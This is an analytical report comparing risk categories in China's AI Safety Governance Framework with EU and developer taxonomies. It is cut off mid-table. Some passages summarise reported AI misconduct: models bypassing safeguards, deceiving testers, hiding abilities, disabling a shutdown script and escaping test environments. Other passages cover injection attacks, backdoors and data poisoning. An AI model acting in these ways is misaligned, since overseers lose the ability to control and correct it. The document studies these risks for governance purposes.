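# Risk categories in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and in European and developer taxonomies

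## What the framework is and how to read it

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that sorts the risks of artificial intelligence into categories and sets out measures against them. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published three versions, one each September since 2024. The current version, Framework 3.0, was published on 14 September 2026. Framework 1.0 (2024) and Framework 2.0 (2025) show how its definitions developed.

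The European Union and the large Western AI developers have also drawn up risk lists, and several entries look the same in English as those in China's framework: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that people can no longer control. Some of these similarities are real, but others come from translation, and some entries that look alike differ in what they oblige anyone to do.

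### Who writes it

TC260 is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. Some English sources still use its older name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China but takes guidance on AI from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025), analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. They count TC260 among the organisations under the CAC.

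TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024. Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, led by the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, which organised the AI institutions, research institutes and companies that wrote it, according to the CAC's announcement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The CAC still classes the framework as a TC260 technical document. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements include the country's most influential government-adjacent technical organisations, leading laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Firms that build AI models therefore helped to describe the risks, which is a reason to read the text more as a consensus among regulators, academics and industry than as a regulator's own view.

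TC260 again organised the work on Framework 3.0. Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technology support. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that 26 institutes, universities and companies took part. All three versions came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, the latest at the opening ceremony in Jinan. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits 3.0 to "the Chinese government", which fairly describes the document's backing but overstates its rank.

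### What force it has

The framework is not binding. DataGuidance's *China*, a legal overview of version 1.0, describes it as neither mandatory law nor a national standard, and Sheehan and Singer also class version 2.0 as non-binding. China does have a national standard on generative AI services, translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Even for that standard, the translators doubt how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures.

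In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law agreed that version 3.0 is not mandatory but called it a *biaochi*, or yardstick. He argued that regulators can judge a company's conduct against it, so companies had better meet it beforehand, and that those that do so voluntarily will also earn more trust from their users. The argument about regulators rests on how Wen expects officials to behave, since the framework itself gives them no new power.

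Other observers agree with Wen on the direction. Geopolitechs sees the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI while it is in no hurry to issue new binding rules. Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which is also voluntary, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 had a draft plan for such standards four months after Framework 1.0.

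There is some dispute about whom the document is for, though it can serve both domestic and foreign readers. It can be read as a work plan for Chinese ministries and developers, or as something closer to diplomacy aimed at foreign governments, in which case its wording deserves more suspicion. Sheehan and Singer weigh both readings of version 2.0 and favour the domestic one. They acknowledge that it has an official English edition and a stated aim of building consensus among governments, but they also note that domestic standards followed version 1.0 and that 2.0 was launched at a Chinese event when the UN General Assembly was a week away. China has since put version 3.0 to more diplomatic use. According to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun pointed to it the day after its release when asked about warnings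 from American AI researchers, shortly before Xi Jinping's expected visit to Washington.

### How each version works

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sums up its core logic in three phrases: classify the risks, respond with technology, govern comprehensively. Earlier versions follow the same sequence. The framework first classifies the risks, then presents technical countermeasures in the same order, so that a reader can go from a type of risk to the engineering work meant to reduce it. The governance measures come next and extend beyond engineers to government agencies, industry associations, research institutions and users. The main text ends with safety guidelines for those who develop, deploy and use AI.

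When the framework pairs a risk with a countermeasure, the pairing shows that the drafters recognised a problem and decided which kind of work should address it, but not that they had a solution. For example, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists the risk that the inner workings of deep learning are opaque, which makes it hard to trace an error to its origin or hold someone to account for it. The matching countermeasure is that explainability and predictability "should be constantly improved", with no test, target or date. Sheehan and Singer make a similar complaint about Version 2.0, whose answer to the risks of open-source models amounts to a call for stronger assessment of how their flaws spread.

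Version 1.0 of the framework divides risks into two families. Inherent risks come from the technology itself (models, algorithms, data, computing facilities), and application risks arise when people misuse or abuse it. Version 1.0 lists the risk of AI slipping out of human control under "ethical risks", within the application family. Version 2.0 added a third family for wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, as SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Geopolitechs incorrectly attributes all three families to version 1.0.

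The framework's classification does not rank risks by priority. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer leave open which of them the Communist Party cares about most. They note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

### Three words that do not translate cleanly

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English writers on AI commonly use "safety" for accidents and harmful behaviour by the system itself, and "security" for protection against deliberate attackers, although *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) observes that people often use the two interchangeably. Translators render *anquan* differently. On the cover of 3.0, it is "Safety" in the framework's title and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* uses "Security" in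 the framework's title. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses "Security", though its Chinese title contains *anquan zhili*, the phrase that TC260 translates as "safety governance". The bilingual text of AI commitments that Chinese companies signed in 2025, reproduced in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang, 2025), uses "Security and Safety" for the one Chinese word.

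The framework's subject therefore differs from what a Western laboratory calls AI safety, despite the English title. In the official English of Framework 1.0, a single entry under "information and content safety" moves from the safety of citizens' lives and property to national security and then to "ideological security". The Chinese text uses *anquan* each time, so a native reader sees one continuous subject where an English reader sees a shift from technical matters to politics.

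*Shikong* (失控), the usual word for "loss of control", is harder still. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that Chinese writing has no established definition of it for AI. In general use, the word can mean that something stops working according to the rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. Either is enough under the centre's proposed definition for AI, so a system that misses its intended objectives would qualify even if its operators could switch it off at any moment.

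The framework uses the word just as loosely. Among the risks of robots that work in groups, 3.0 uses *shikong* for a single machine that goes wrong in a warehouse or on a production line. Its fifth principle uses the same word for agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, whose behaviour gets out of hand. For the larger fear that AI might leave human control altogether, the introduction to the risk chapter uses a different phrase, *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), literally "break away from human control". The English text of 1.0 uses "loss of control" in a passage on faults in sectors such as finance, energy and transport, next to degraded performance and interruptions, but uses "uncontrollable" in the entry on AI seizing control from humans. A reader who searches that text for "loss of control" will therefore find the passage on sector faults and miss the entry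 on AI seizing control.

The clearest illustration is a clause in Framework 2.0 about weapons. CISS prints it in both languages, together with the clause on AI escaping human control:

| Chinese heading | Word for word | English heading | The danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons knowledge and capability go out of control | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" | Extremists or terrorists learn from a model how to make and use weapons |
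| "自我意识"觉醒、脱离人类控制 | "Self-awareness" awakens, breaks away from human control | "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control" | An AI system gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control |

In English the two headings seem to be variants of one risk, and a reader with the Western idea of loss of control in mind might count both as agreement with it. That would be wrong for the weapons clause, which concerns what people do with a model, not a model acting against its operators' will. The clause corresponds to the Western category of weapons misuse, and a reader who files it under loss of control will miss that agreement. Translation is only part of the problem, because the Chinese concept, *shikong*, is wider than the Western one. The Tsinghua glossary includes the escape of weapons knowledge under it.

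Smaller translation slips also affect the meaning. The weapons clause warns of danger if nobody manages the knowledge effectively. The English in the glossary reverses this condition with a double negative, "Without insufficient management", where China Daily has "If not effectively governed". In the other clause, the Chinese says that one cannot rule out (*bu paichu*) a sudden leap in machine intelligence, while the English says that AI "may" undergo one. The Chinese sounds like a remote possibility that the drafters felt bound to mention, but the English could be read as an ordinary forecast.

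The third word, *yansheng* (衍生), is the name of the third family of risks. The English contents page of 3.0 has "secondary" in chapter 2 and "derivative" in chapter 3 for the same Chinese word. SESEC chose "derivative" for 2.0, while Guo, in PTI's report, used "inherent and secondary risks". Both translations refer to the same category, which covers effects that follow from the spread of AI through society. This category includes the possibility that AI escapes human control, so "secondary" does not mean minor.

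Specialists on both sides know about the problem. In February 2025, the Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, met in Munich and proposed 20 terms for AI risks. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides then exchanged definitions for nine of them. A practical way to read the framework is to compare what each clause describes and give little weight to its heading.

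### The Western documents

This report compares the Chinese framework with five other texts. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers of general-purpose models can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The other three are company policies for models that could cause severe harm: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company can rewrite its own policy when it likes, so the five texts differ from one another in legal force as much as they differ from the Chinese framework.

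### Category, grade and threshold

They also differ in their basic unit. A hazard category is a type or source of harm, such as cyberattacks or biased output. Putting a risk in a category only identifies what people are talking about. Most of the Chinese framework consists of such categories.

A risk grade is a judgement of how serious the risk is in a particular use. Framework 2.0 introduced five grades, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where the system is applied, how intelligent it is and how many people or processes rely on it. TC260 keeps these three factors in 3.0. If one clinic uses a model to sort its appointments and a national hospital network uses the same model to decide who gets treated first, the hazard category, wrong output, is the same, but the second use would presumably get a higher grade.

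A capability threshold applies to a model regardless of how it is used. The developer sets a level of ability in advance, tests for it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it, even if the model has no customers yet. The closest equivalent in the Chinese framework is level of intelligence, which is one of three factors that determine a grade. Depending on how the factors combine, a very capable model in a modest use might receive a modest grade, even though it would already have reached the threshold in a developer's policy.

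A Chinese category and a Western threshold on the same subject are therefore weak evidence of agreement. Both sides may fear AI-driven cyberattacks while only one has said at what point it will act. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". If he is right, comparing categories alone will make the two sides look closer than they are, because priorities show up mainly in grades, thresholds and the duties attached to them.

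## How the Chinese framework sorts risks across three versions

TC260 sorts risks into inherent, application and secondary branches by where they arise, not by how much harm they could do. The first group in Framework 3.0 therefore includes both a chatbot making up a fact and a model refusing its user's instructions.

In the introduction to the risk chapter, TC260 derives the three branches of version 3.0 from three descriptions of AI. AI is a product of information technology, so its models, data and computers have flaws like any other software or hardware. It is also a tool for raising productivity, which people can use carelessly or for harm. Finally, it is a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, so it affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and might break away from human control.

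Some risks are hard to sort by this rule. An attacker who hides instructions in a document to make a model ignore its safeguards is misusing the model, but TC260 lists the attack as an inherent risk, presumably because it exploits a weakness in the model. Supply chain risks are harder to place. Both 1.0 and 3.0 class export controls by other countries as an inherent risk, although a foreign government's decision is not a flaw in the technology. OhmyNews considers this the most noteworthy clause in 3.0. The clause reads more like a political complaint than a result of the sorting rule.

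### Framework 1.0: two branches

TC260's first tree has 26 entries at its lowest level, 13 in each branch.

| Branch | Group | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Poor explainability; bias and discrimination; weak robustness; stealing and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack |
| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection and use; improper content and poisoning; unregulated labelling; leakage |
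| Inherent | AI systems | Defects and backdoors; computing infrastructure; supply chain |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content; confusion over what is real; leaks through improper use; cyberattacks; flaws that spread through reused models |
| Application | Real world | Failures in economic and social sectors; crime; misuse of dual-use technology |
| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons"; cognitive warfare |
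| Application | Ethical | Discrimination and the intelligence divide; disruption of the social order; uncontrollable AI |

The inherent risk groups follow the parts of an AI system: the model, its training data, and the chips and software it runs on. The application risk groups are named for where the harm appears, whether on networks, in economic and physical life, in people's beliefs or in social norms. A risk's origin therefore determines only whether it is classed as inherent or application. Within each branch, the framework uses whatever divisions suit the material.

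The ethical group never fitted its branch well. TC260 attributes risks outside the technology itself to "misuse, abuse, and malicious use". But AI can change the job market even when it works exactly as its makers intended, and a system could gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people without anyone misusing it. Because the framework had only two branches, it listed both risks under applications.

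The number of entries is also a poor guide to importance. A single entry on dual-use technology covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles and cyber weapons, while training data labelling has its own entry.

### Framework 2.0: wider effects on society

TC260 revised the list after a year. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), the drafters explain in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation". They cite the arrival of strong reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and the release of small, efficient open-weight models, which made AI systems much easier to deploy. Geopolitechs adds the development of large models into agents and progress on brain-computer interfaces.

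The main structural change was the secondary branch, which included some new entries. Jiang quotes one on a marked fall in demand for traditional work as capital, technology and data gain importance, and another on the disorderly build-out of computing centres, which consumes electricity, land and water. The branch also covers products that imitate human company and make their users emotionally dependent. Sheehan and Singer also found warnings that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn, research and create, and that easier access to biological information raises ethical problems in fields such as genetics.

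Version 2.0 kept other entries from 1.0 with little change. Its passage on social order repeats the first version almost word for word, describing new tools and relations of production, a faster restructuring of traditional industries, and changing views on employment, childbirth and education. The entry on AI escaping human control also moved from the ethical group to the secondary branch. It kept its list of dangers and gained the sentence about a sudden leap in machine intelligence.

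The new branch adds scientific activity, which had no entry in version 1.0. Social structures and humanity's long-term survival were already in 1.0, at the end of a list of misuses, and the main change was to give them a branch of their own. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents the branch as a larger break. In a commentary that Jiang reports, he argues that it brings all three subjects into the scope of AI safety governance. But if Sheehan and Singer's "nearly thirty" is right, version 2.0 added only a few entries to the original 26, which fits the view that the change was smaller.

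The new branch separates two kinds of problem that need different responses. For example, a developer can filter training data to keep out weapons knowledge, but cannot restore demand for a type of labour that way.

### Open-weight models in Framework 2.0

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of models with open weights. They describe two concerns. The first is that a weakness in an open base model can carry over into all the products that other companies build by fine-tuning it (training it further for their own purposes). The second is that open base models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

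Version 1.0 already had an entry on flaws that pass from a foundation model to the models that developers build from it, although TC260 listed it under cyberspace risks and did not mention whether the weights were open. Version 2.0 linked the spread of flaws to open release and added the risk that criminals deliberately retrain a model. Openness matters much more for deliberate retraining, because a criminal who can reach a model only through its maker's servers cannot freely retrain it.

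TC260 lists open models as a source of risk, although it had some reason not to. Sheehan and Singer note that the Chinese government has generally supported open-source models, and Outlook India reports that Chinese developers increasingly promote open weights while leading American companies keep theirs private. Because the entry concerns a strength of China's own industry, it is more credible as a technical judgement than it would be if only foreign companies released such models.

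### Why TC260 revised the list again

In the preface to 3.0, TC260 describes the past year's change in AI as a move from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". It attributes this to better planning of long tasks, longer memory, stronger reasoning, and agents that call tools and work across several applications. Such products have also reached ordinary users as work assistants, personal assistants and phones with built-in agents.

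The resulting dangers, according to the AI Safety Governance Framework, are that AI makes cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that closer links with the physical world let network problems spread into it. For the longer term, the framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself at a growing pace and raises the question of whether people will still be able to foresee and control AI's direction.

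These reasons closely match the new structure. The application branch now opens with groups for agents, embodied AI (robots and other machines that sense and act in the physical world) and the impact on cybersecurity. The more distant worry about control falls under the secondary risks. OhmyNews considers the separate groups for agents and embodied AI the largest structural change in 3.0. In its report, Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who called the framework a yardstick, explains that data used to flow from the real world into digital systems, but what an agent computes online now has effects in the physical world.

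| Branch | Group | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models | Hallucination; unreliable safety mechanisms; injection attacks; behaviour that departs from expectations |
| Inherent | Algorithms | Poor explainability; bias and discrimination; weak robustness |
| Inherent | Data | Improper content; unclear sources; incomplete labelling; poisoning; irregular handling; false information about individuals; flawed synthetic data |
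| Inherent | Computing facilities and operating environment | Computing power; components; supply chain |
| Application | Agents | Identity and permissions; reasoning and planning; tool calls; memory |
| Application | Embodied AI | Perception; physical action; interaction with people; group coordination |
| Application | Impact on cybersecurity | Spread of attack capability; lagging defences; attacks that agents start themselves |

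Further application risks and the secondary branch follow these groups. Page counts roughly show where the drafters put their effort. In the Chinese text of 3.0, application risks take up about six pages, inherent risks three, and secondary risks two. In the English text of 1.0, the two branches were much closer in length, at about three and four pages.

The first version of the framework had entries on data, algorithms, models, applications and the supply chain. CCTV News understates that coverage when it describes version 3.0 as widening the view from single technical steps to the whole process, including those five areas.

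### Models and algorithms

Version 1.0 put models and algorithms in one group of six entries. Version 3.0 separates them into two groups, with seven entries in total. The three algorithm entries (explainability, bias and robustness) came first in the old group and have changed little. Most of the changes are to the entries on models.

Hallucination now comes first, up from fifth in version 1.0, where it was called "unreliable output" and covered untrue or unreasonable content that a model presents as fact. TC260 has added output that strays from the context the user supplied. It explains that models fit limited data to a complicated world, and that decisions based on statistics cannot be completely reliable. The framework therefore treats hallucination as a limit of current technology, which engineers can reduce but not simply fix.

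The entry on injection attacks combines several risks that version 1.0 listed separately. An attacker can craft an input that misleads the model, insert malicious instructions to bypass its guardrails, or alter its weights and plant a backdoor.

The entry on behaviour that departs from expectations has no counterpart in the inherent branch of version 1.0. It concerns a model that breaks rules to complete a task. Such a model might take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed note beside the entry cites industry reports of models doing some of these things, including disabling a shutdown script, but names no model or company.

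Version 1.0 had only one entry on AI acting against people's will, and it concerned systems that might become uncontrollable "in the future". TC260 now classes present misbehaviour as a model defect, under inherent risks, and keeps the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether under secondary risks. This follows from sorting risks by origin, but it separates the early signs of loss of control from the risk itself, so someone who reads only the secondary branch will miss the evidence that this risk is more than speculative.

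### Closed and open models side by side

In the entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 first states that any model fails to learn the safety rules if developers do not align it well enough during training. It then criticises closed and open models in turn.

With a closed model, the vendor alone designs the safety mechanism. The framework criticizes this mechanism for having opaque rules, being hard for outsiders to audit, not letting users adjust it, and being poor at telling situations apart. The mechanism might, for example, give a nurse and a poisoner the same refusal. With an open model, people may remove, weaken or bypass the mechanism. The developer cannot repair every copy at once because it cannot recall those already downloaded, whereas a vendor that runs a closed model on its own servers can change it for all customers overnight.

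The entry names no country, but its criticism of closed models falls mostly on American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and its criticism of open models mostly on Chinese developers. It is balanced in form, although it has more complaints about closed models. A closed model may have a sound safety mechanism that nobody outside the company can verify, whereas an open model may have lost its mechanism entirely, which is usually the more serious fault for preventing misuse.

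The two halves are also in tension. TC260 faults closed models because users cannot adjust the safety mechanism, and open models because users can remove it. A design that avoided both faults would let users adapt the rules to their own situation but not switch them off. TC260 may well want this, but the entry does not describe such a design, and open weights make it hard to allow adjustment without also allowing removal.

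Version 2.0 focused mainly on what open models pass on to other products and to criminals. In 3.0, the entry covers the safeguards themselves, and openness is one of two ways they can fail.

### Data and computing facilities

The data group has grown from four entries to seven, the largest increase in the inherent branch. Part of the growth comes from splitting an entry that, in 1.0, covered both harmful training content and poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data. TC260 has also extended poisoning to systems already in use, where an attacker can alter the web pages, document stores or agent memories that a model draws on. The entries on improper data collection and leakage have merged. The framework notes that a model's parameters can contain sensitive information, which leading questions or an attack may extract.

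Version 1.0 did not list three of the entries separately. One covers developers who keep no record of where their training data came from or take no effective steps to ensure its source is lawful. Another covers models that produce inaccurate or incomplete information about a real person.

The third is about synthetic data, which is training data generated by an AI system. If developers check it poorly, or mix it into the training set round after round without identifying it, the model drifts away from reality. It loses rare cases, generalises less well and accumulates errors and biases from earlier rounds, and its performance may decline. Synthetic data also does not automatically protect privacy, because attackers can use it to work out the original data.

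Version 1.0 named intellectual property in two of its entries on inherent risks, one on the theft of algorithms and the other on improper training content. The inherent-risk entries in version 3.0 no longer name it and refer only to whether data sources are lawful.

The group on computing facilities covers the same three subjects that 1.0 listed under "AI systems", in more detail. Flaws in chips, scheduling platforms or computing networks can let attackers change a model, steal its weights, or hijack or interrupt a training run. The entry on components now includes the skills, plug-ins and service interfaces that agents call.

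### Agents

TC260 organises the new group around how an agent works. The group has entries for an agent's identity and permissions, its planning, the tools it calls to carry out a plan, and its memory of what it has done.

Poor management of identity and permissions can let an attacker take over an agent's credentials or impersonate it, or leave the agent with more authority than it needs. When planning, the agent may misread the user's intention, stray from the task or have its goal hijacked because of design limits, changes in its environment or outside interference. The tools it calls may be compromised or return polluted data. Its memory, both short-term context and long-term storage, may keep information it should have deleted, distort what it stores, or be vulnerable to theft and tampering.

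Chinese authorities had recent experience of these problems. According to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*, a national vulnerability database recorded 111 flaws linked to OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, between 14 and 28 April 2026. The country's computer virus response centre also found many counterfeit OpenClaw skill packages containing Trojan viruses. Companies were already using such agents widely. The cloud provider Tuya Smart, for example, said it had given its whole workforce "digital employees" based on modified versions of OpenClaw.

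The same report notes that OWASP, an international software security foundation, lists goal hijacking and tool misuse among the main threats to agents. Both have close equivalents in TC260's group of risks. The overlap suggests that the drafters worked from problems familiar to security engineers outside China as well, and that this part of the framework should be among the easiest to compare with foreign lists.

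Agents also have their own appendix, which runs to about nine pages in Chinese, nearly as long as the chapter on risk categories. OhmyNews compares its measures to personnel management, under which an agent receives an identity and limited authority, needs human approval for risky actions, and loses its credentials when it is retired. The article concludes that China now governs the actor instead of the model. That overstates the change in the risk categories, because the inherent branch still starts with models. The conclusion fits the application branch better, because two of its opening groups are kinds of system, whereas 1.0 grouped application risks by where harm appears.

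### Embodied AI

In version 1.0, physical harm from AI had no group of its own. A single entry on economic and social sectors mentioned self-driving cars and medical diagnosis alongside finance and energy. TC260 now covers these risks in sequence, from a machine's perception to its actions and then its interactions with people and other machines.

A robot's cameras and other sensors can fail because someone jams or deceives them, an object blocks the view, or the light changes suddenly. In a factory, an operating theatre or traffic, a mistaken decision can then damage property or injure someone. The framework attributes such accidents to hallucinations in the underlying model, perception errors, faulty control algorithms and broken hardware, among other causes. An inherent risk can therefore cause an application risk.

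The entry on interaction covers robots that provide care or companionship. If a robot's design is too human, people may mistake what they are dealing with, or become emotionally dependent and open to manipulation. It may also be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Version 2.0 put emotional dependence on human-like products in the secondary branch, but TC260 treats it as an application risk for robots, so the branch can depend on the kind of product as well as the harm.

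The last entry concerns machines that work in groups, such as warehouse robots, connected vehicles and drone swarms. One faulty machine, a weakness in the protocol the machines share or a malicious participant can set off a chain of failures. The group can also behave unexpectedly when no single machine is at fault, and testing each machine separately would not reveal the problem.

### Cybersecurity and the remaining risks

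The cybersecurity group expands what was mainly a single entry in version 1.0 on the use of AI in attacks. The group covers the spread of attack skills to more people, defences that fall behind, and attacks that an agent starts without being asked.

Much of the rest of the list in 3.0 is older. OhmyNews reports that it includes cognitive warfare, information cocoons and illegal content that threatens ideological security, all of which appeared among the application risks in 1.0. Version 3.0 adds case studies of newer practices, such as social platforms only for agents and attempts to skew AI answers by planting material for AI systems to pick up.

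The article also mentions the loss of cultural diversity, the intelligence divide (unequal access to AI between regions) and the limits that carbon neutrality imposes. These fit the description of the secondary branch in the introduction to the risk chapter. The intelligence divide was an ethical risk in version 1.0.

### Individual risks from version to version

| Risk | Framework 1.0 | Later versions | Change |
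|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up output | Inherent: "unreliable output" | 3.0: "hallucination", first entry under models | Renamed |
| Theft of and tampering with models | Inherent: one entry | 3.0: tampering mainly under injection attacks, theft of weights under computing power | Split |
| Harmful and poisoned training data | Inherent: one entry | 3.0: two entries | Split |
| Intellectual property | Named in two inherent entries | 3.0: not named in the inherent branch | Dropped from the branch |
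| Models that break rules or deceive testers | No entry | 3.0: inherent, under models | Added |
| Flaws in reused models | Application: cyberspace | 2.0: extended to open-source models | Widened |
| Agents | No entry | 3.0: application group with four entries | Added |
| Robots and vehicles | Application: part of one real-world entry | 3.0: application group with four entries | Expanded |
| Cyberattacks | Application: mainly one cyberspace entry | 3.0: application group of their own | Expanded |
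| Loss of work | Application: part of the entry on social order | 2.0: entry in the secondary branch | Split and moved |
| Escape from human control | Application: ethical | 2.0 and 3.0: secondary branch | Moved |

Version 3.0 lists more risks than the first version, which had 26 in total. Its inherent branch has 17 entries, and the groups for agents, embodied AI and cybersecurity bring the count to at least 28, not including the remaining application risks or the secondary branch.

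However, the entries overlap, so a longer list does not mean that TC260 has found an equal number of new dangers. Tampering with an agent's memory comes under both data poisoning and agents. A malicious plug-in could be a component risk or a tool risk. Similar incidents also appear in two places. The boxed note on model behaviour mentions models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems, and a note in the cybersecurity group describes advanced models getting past the limits of a test environment and connecting to external networks. Classified by origin, the first is a defect of the model and the second is a risk of its use, but an engineer investigating such a breakout would probably see one event.

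## How the EU and Western developers choose their categories

TC260 sorts risks by where they arise and includes a wide range of them, from a blocked camera on a robot to falling demand for labour. The EU and the large Western developers first select which risks to cover. European law classifies AI systems by what people use them for and models by how capable they are, while the developers include only capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe.

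### The AI Act: one scheme for uses, another for models

The AI Act contains two schemes. One covers AI systems, meaning finished products with a purpose, and sorts them by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and manipulation that causes people serious harm. It classes a longer list of uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants, grading students, assessing creditworthiness and helping to run critical infrastructure. A lighter tier carries only transparency duties. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Most other uses carry no special duties.

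Using a language model to rank job applicants falls in the high-risk tier, but using the same model to draft a staff newsletter falls in no tier. Many of TC260's entries therefore have a European counterpart that is easy to miss. Framework 3.0 lists bias as a property of algorithms, whereas the Act mostly addresses it where it harms people, in hiring or lending. The Chinese entry on confusion over what is real corresponds to the European duty to disclose deepfakes.

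The Act's other scheme covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and are often built into other companies' products. It defines a single category, systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that depend on it.

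The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter doubt that this threshold will keep working. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Their statement accompanies the text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

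The definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, so a danger no longer qualifies once ordinary models can do the same damage, even if it is just as great. TC260 sets no such condition, and it revised its list in 2025 partly because small, efficient models had spread.

### The Code of Practice: four named risks and a search for others

The Act does not list the systemic risks that a provider must examine, but the Code lists some of them. A provider that signs the Code must always examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also follow a set procedure to look for other risks.

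The provider first lists the risks that its model could pose to the five interests in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole. The examples in the Code's chapter go far beyond weapons and hacking, and include harm to privacy, mental health, the environment, animals and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power and images of child sexual abuse. The provider must consider outside research, incidents and near misses with its own and similar models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel.

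The provider then examines the nature of each risk. As in the legal definition, the risk must be linked to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the market and be able to spread at scale. Six other characteristics count in favour but are not required. The risk may grow as models become more capable or as they reach more people. It may develop faster than anyone can respond, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse or allow a few people to do disproportionate harm.

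The provider adds to the list of four named risks any others it judges to be systemic. For each risk on the list, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, tests the model, estimates the harm's probability and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Discrimination in hiring, for example, is clearly a risk to fundamental rights, and it could spread through every recruitment product that uses the model. But a much weaker model can discriminate just as much, so the risk is hardly specific to advanced capabilities. A provider would probably exclude it for that reason, which leaves it to the Act's high-risk tier. The risk from a model that trades for many banks would be harder to exclude, because one flaw could affect all of them within minutes and the banks would trust only a very capable model with the work.

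When examining a risk, the provider also considers its sources, and here the European text is much closer to the Chinese one. The chapter lists 37 possible sources, grouped by what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and the setting in which people use it. They include hallucination, discriminatory bias, poor reliability, lack of explainability, theft of the model and removal of its guardrails. Most of these are entries in TC260's inherent branch. TC260 counts hallucination as a risk in itself, whereas the Code treats it as a possible source of risk and so does not include it in its risk headings.

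The open search may add little in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a policy for an imaginary developer that wants to comply with the Code. The developer always selects the four named risks and adds others if they stem from advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact at scale. In the August draft, the developer also publishes its reasons for including or excluding each risk. METR names no fifth risk, though it reminds developers to cover every risk they select. OpenAI's public summary of its own policy under the Code, discussed below, lists only the four.

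### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules for admitting a category. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has "Tracked Categories", for which the company tests its models and prepares safeguards. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets all five of the framework's criteria. The right-hand column below applies these criteria to Chinese entries as an illustration and does not represent OpenAI's judgement.

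| Criterion | What it requires | Chinese entry that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
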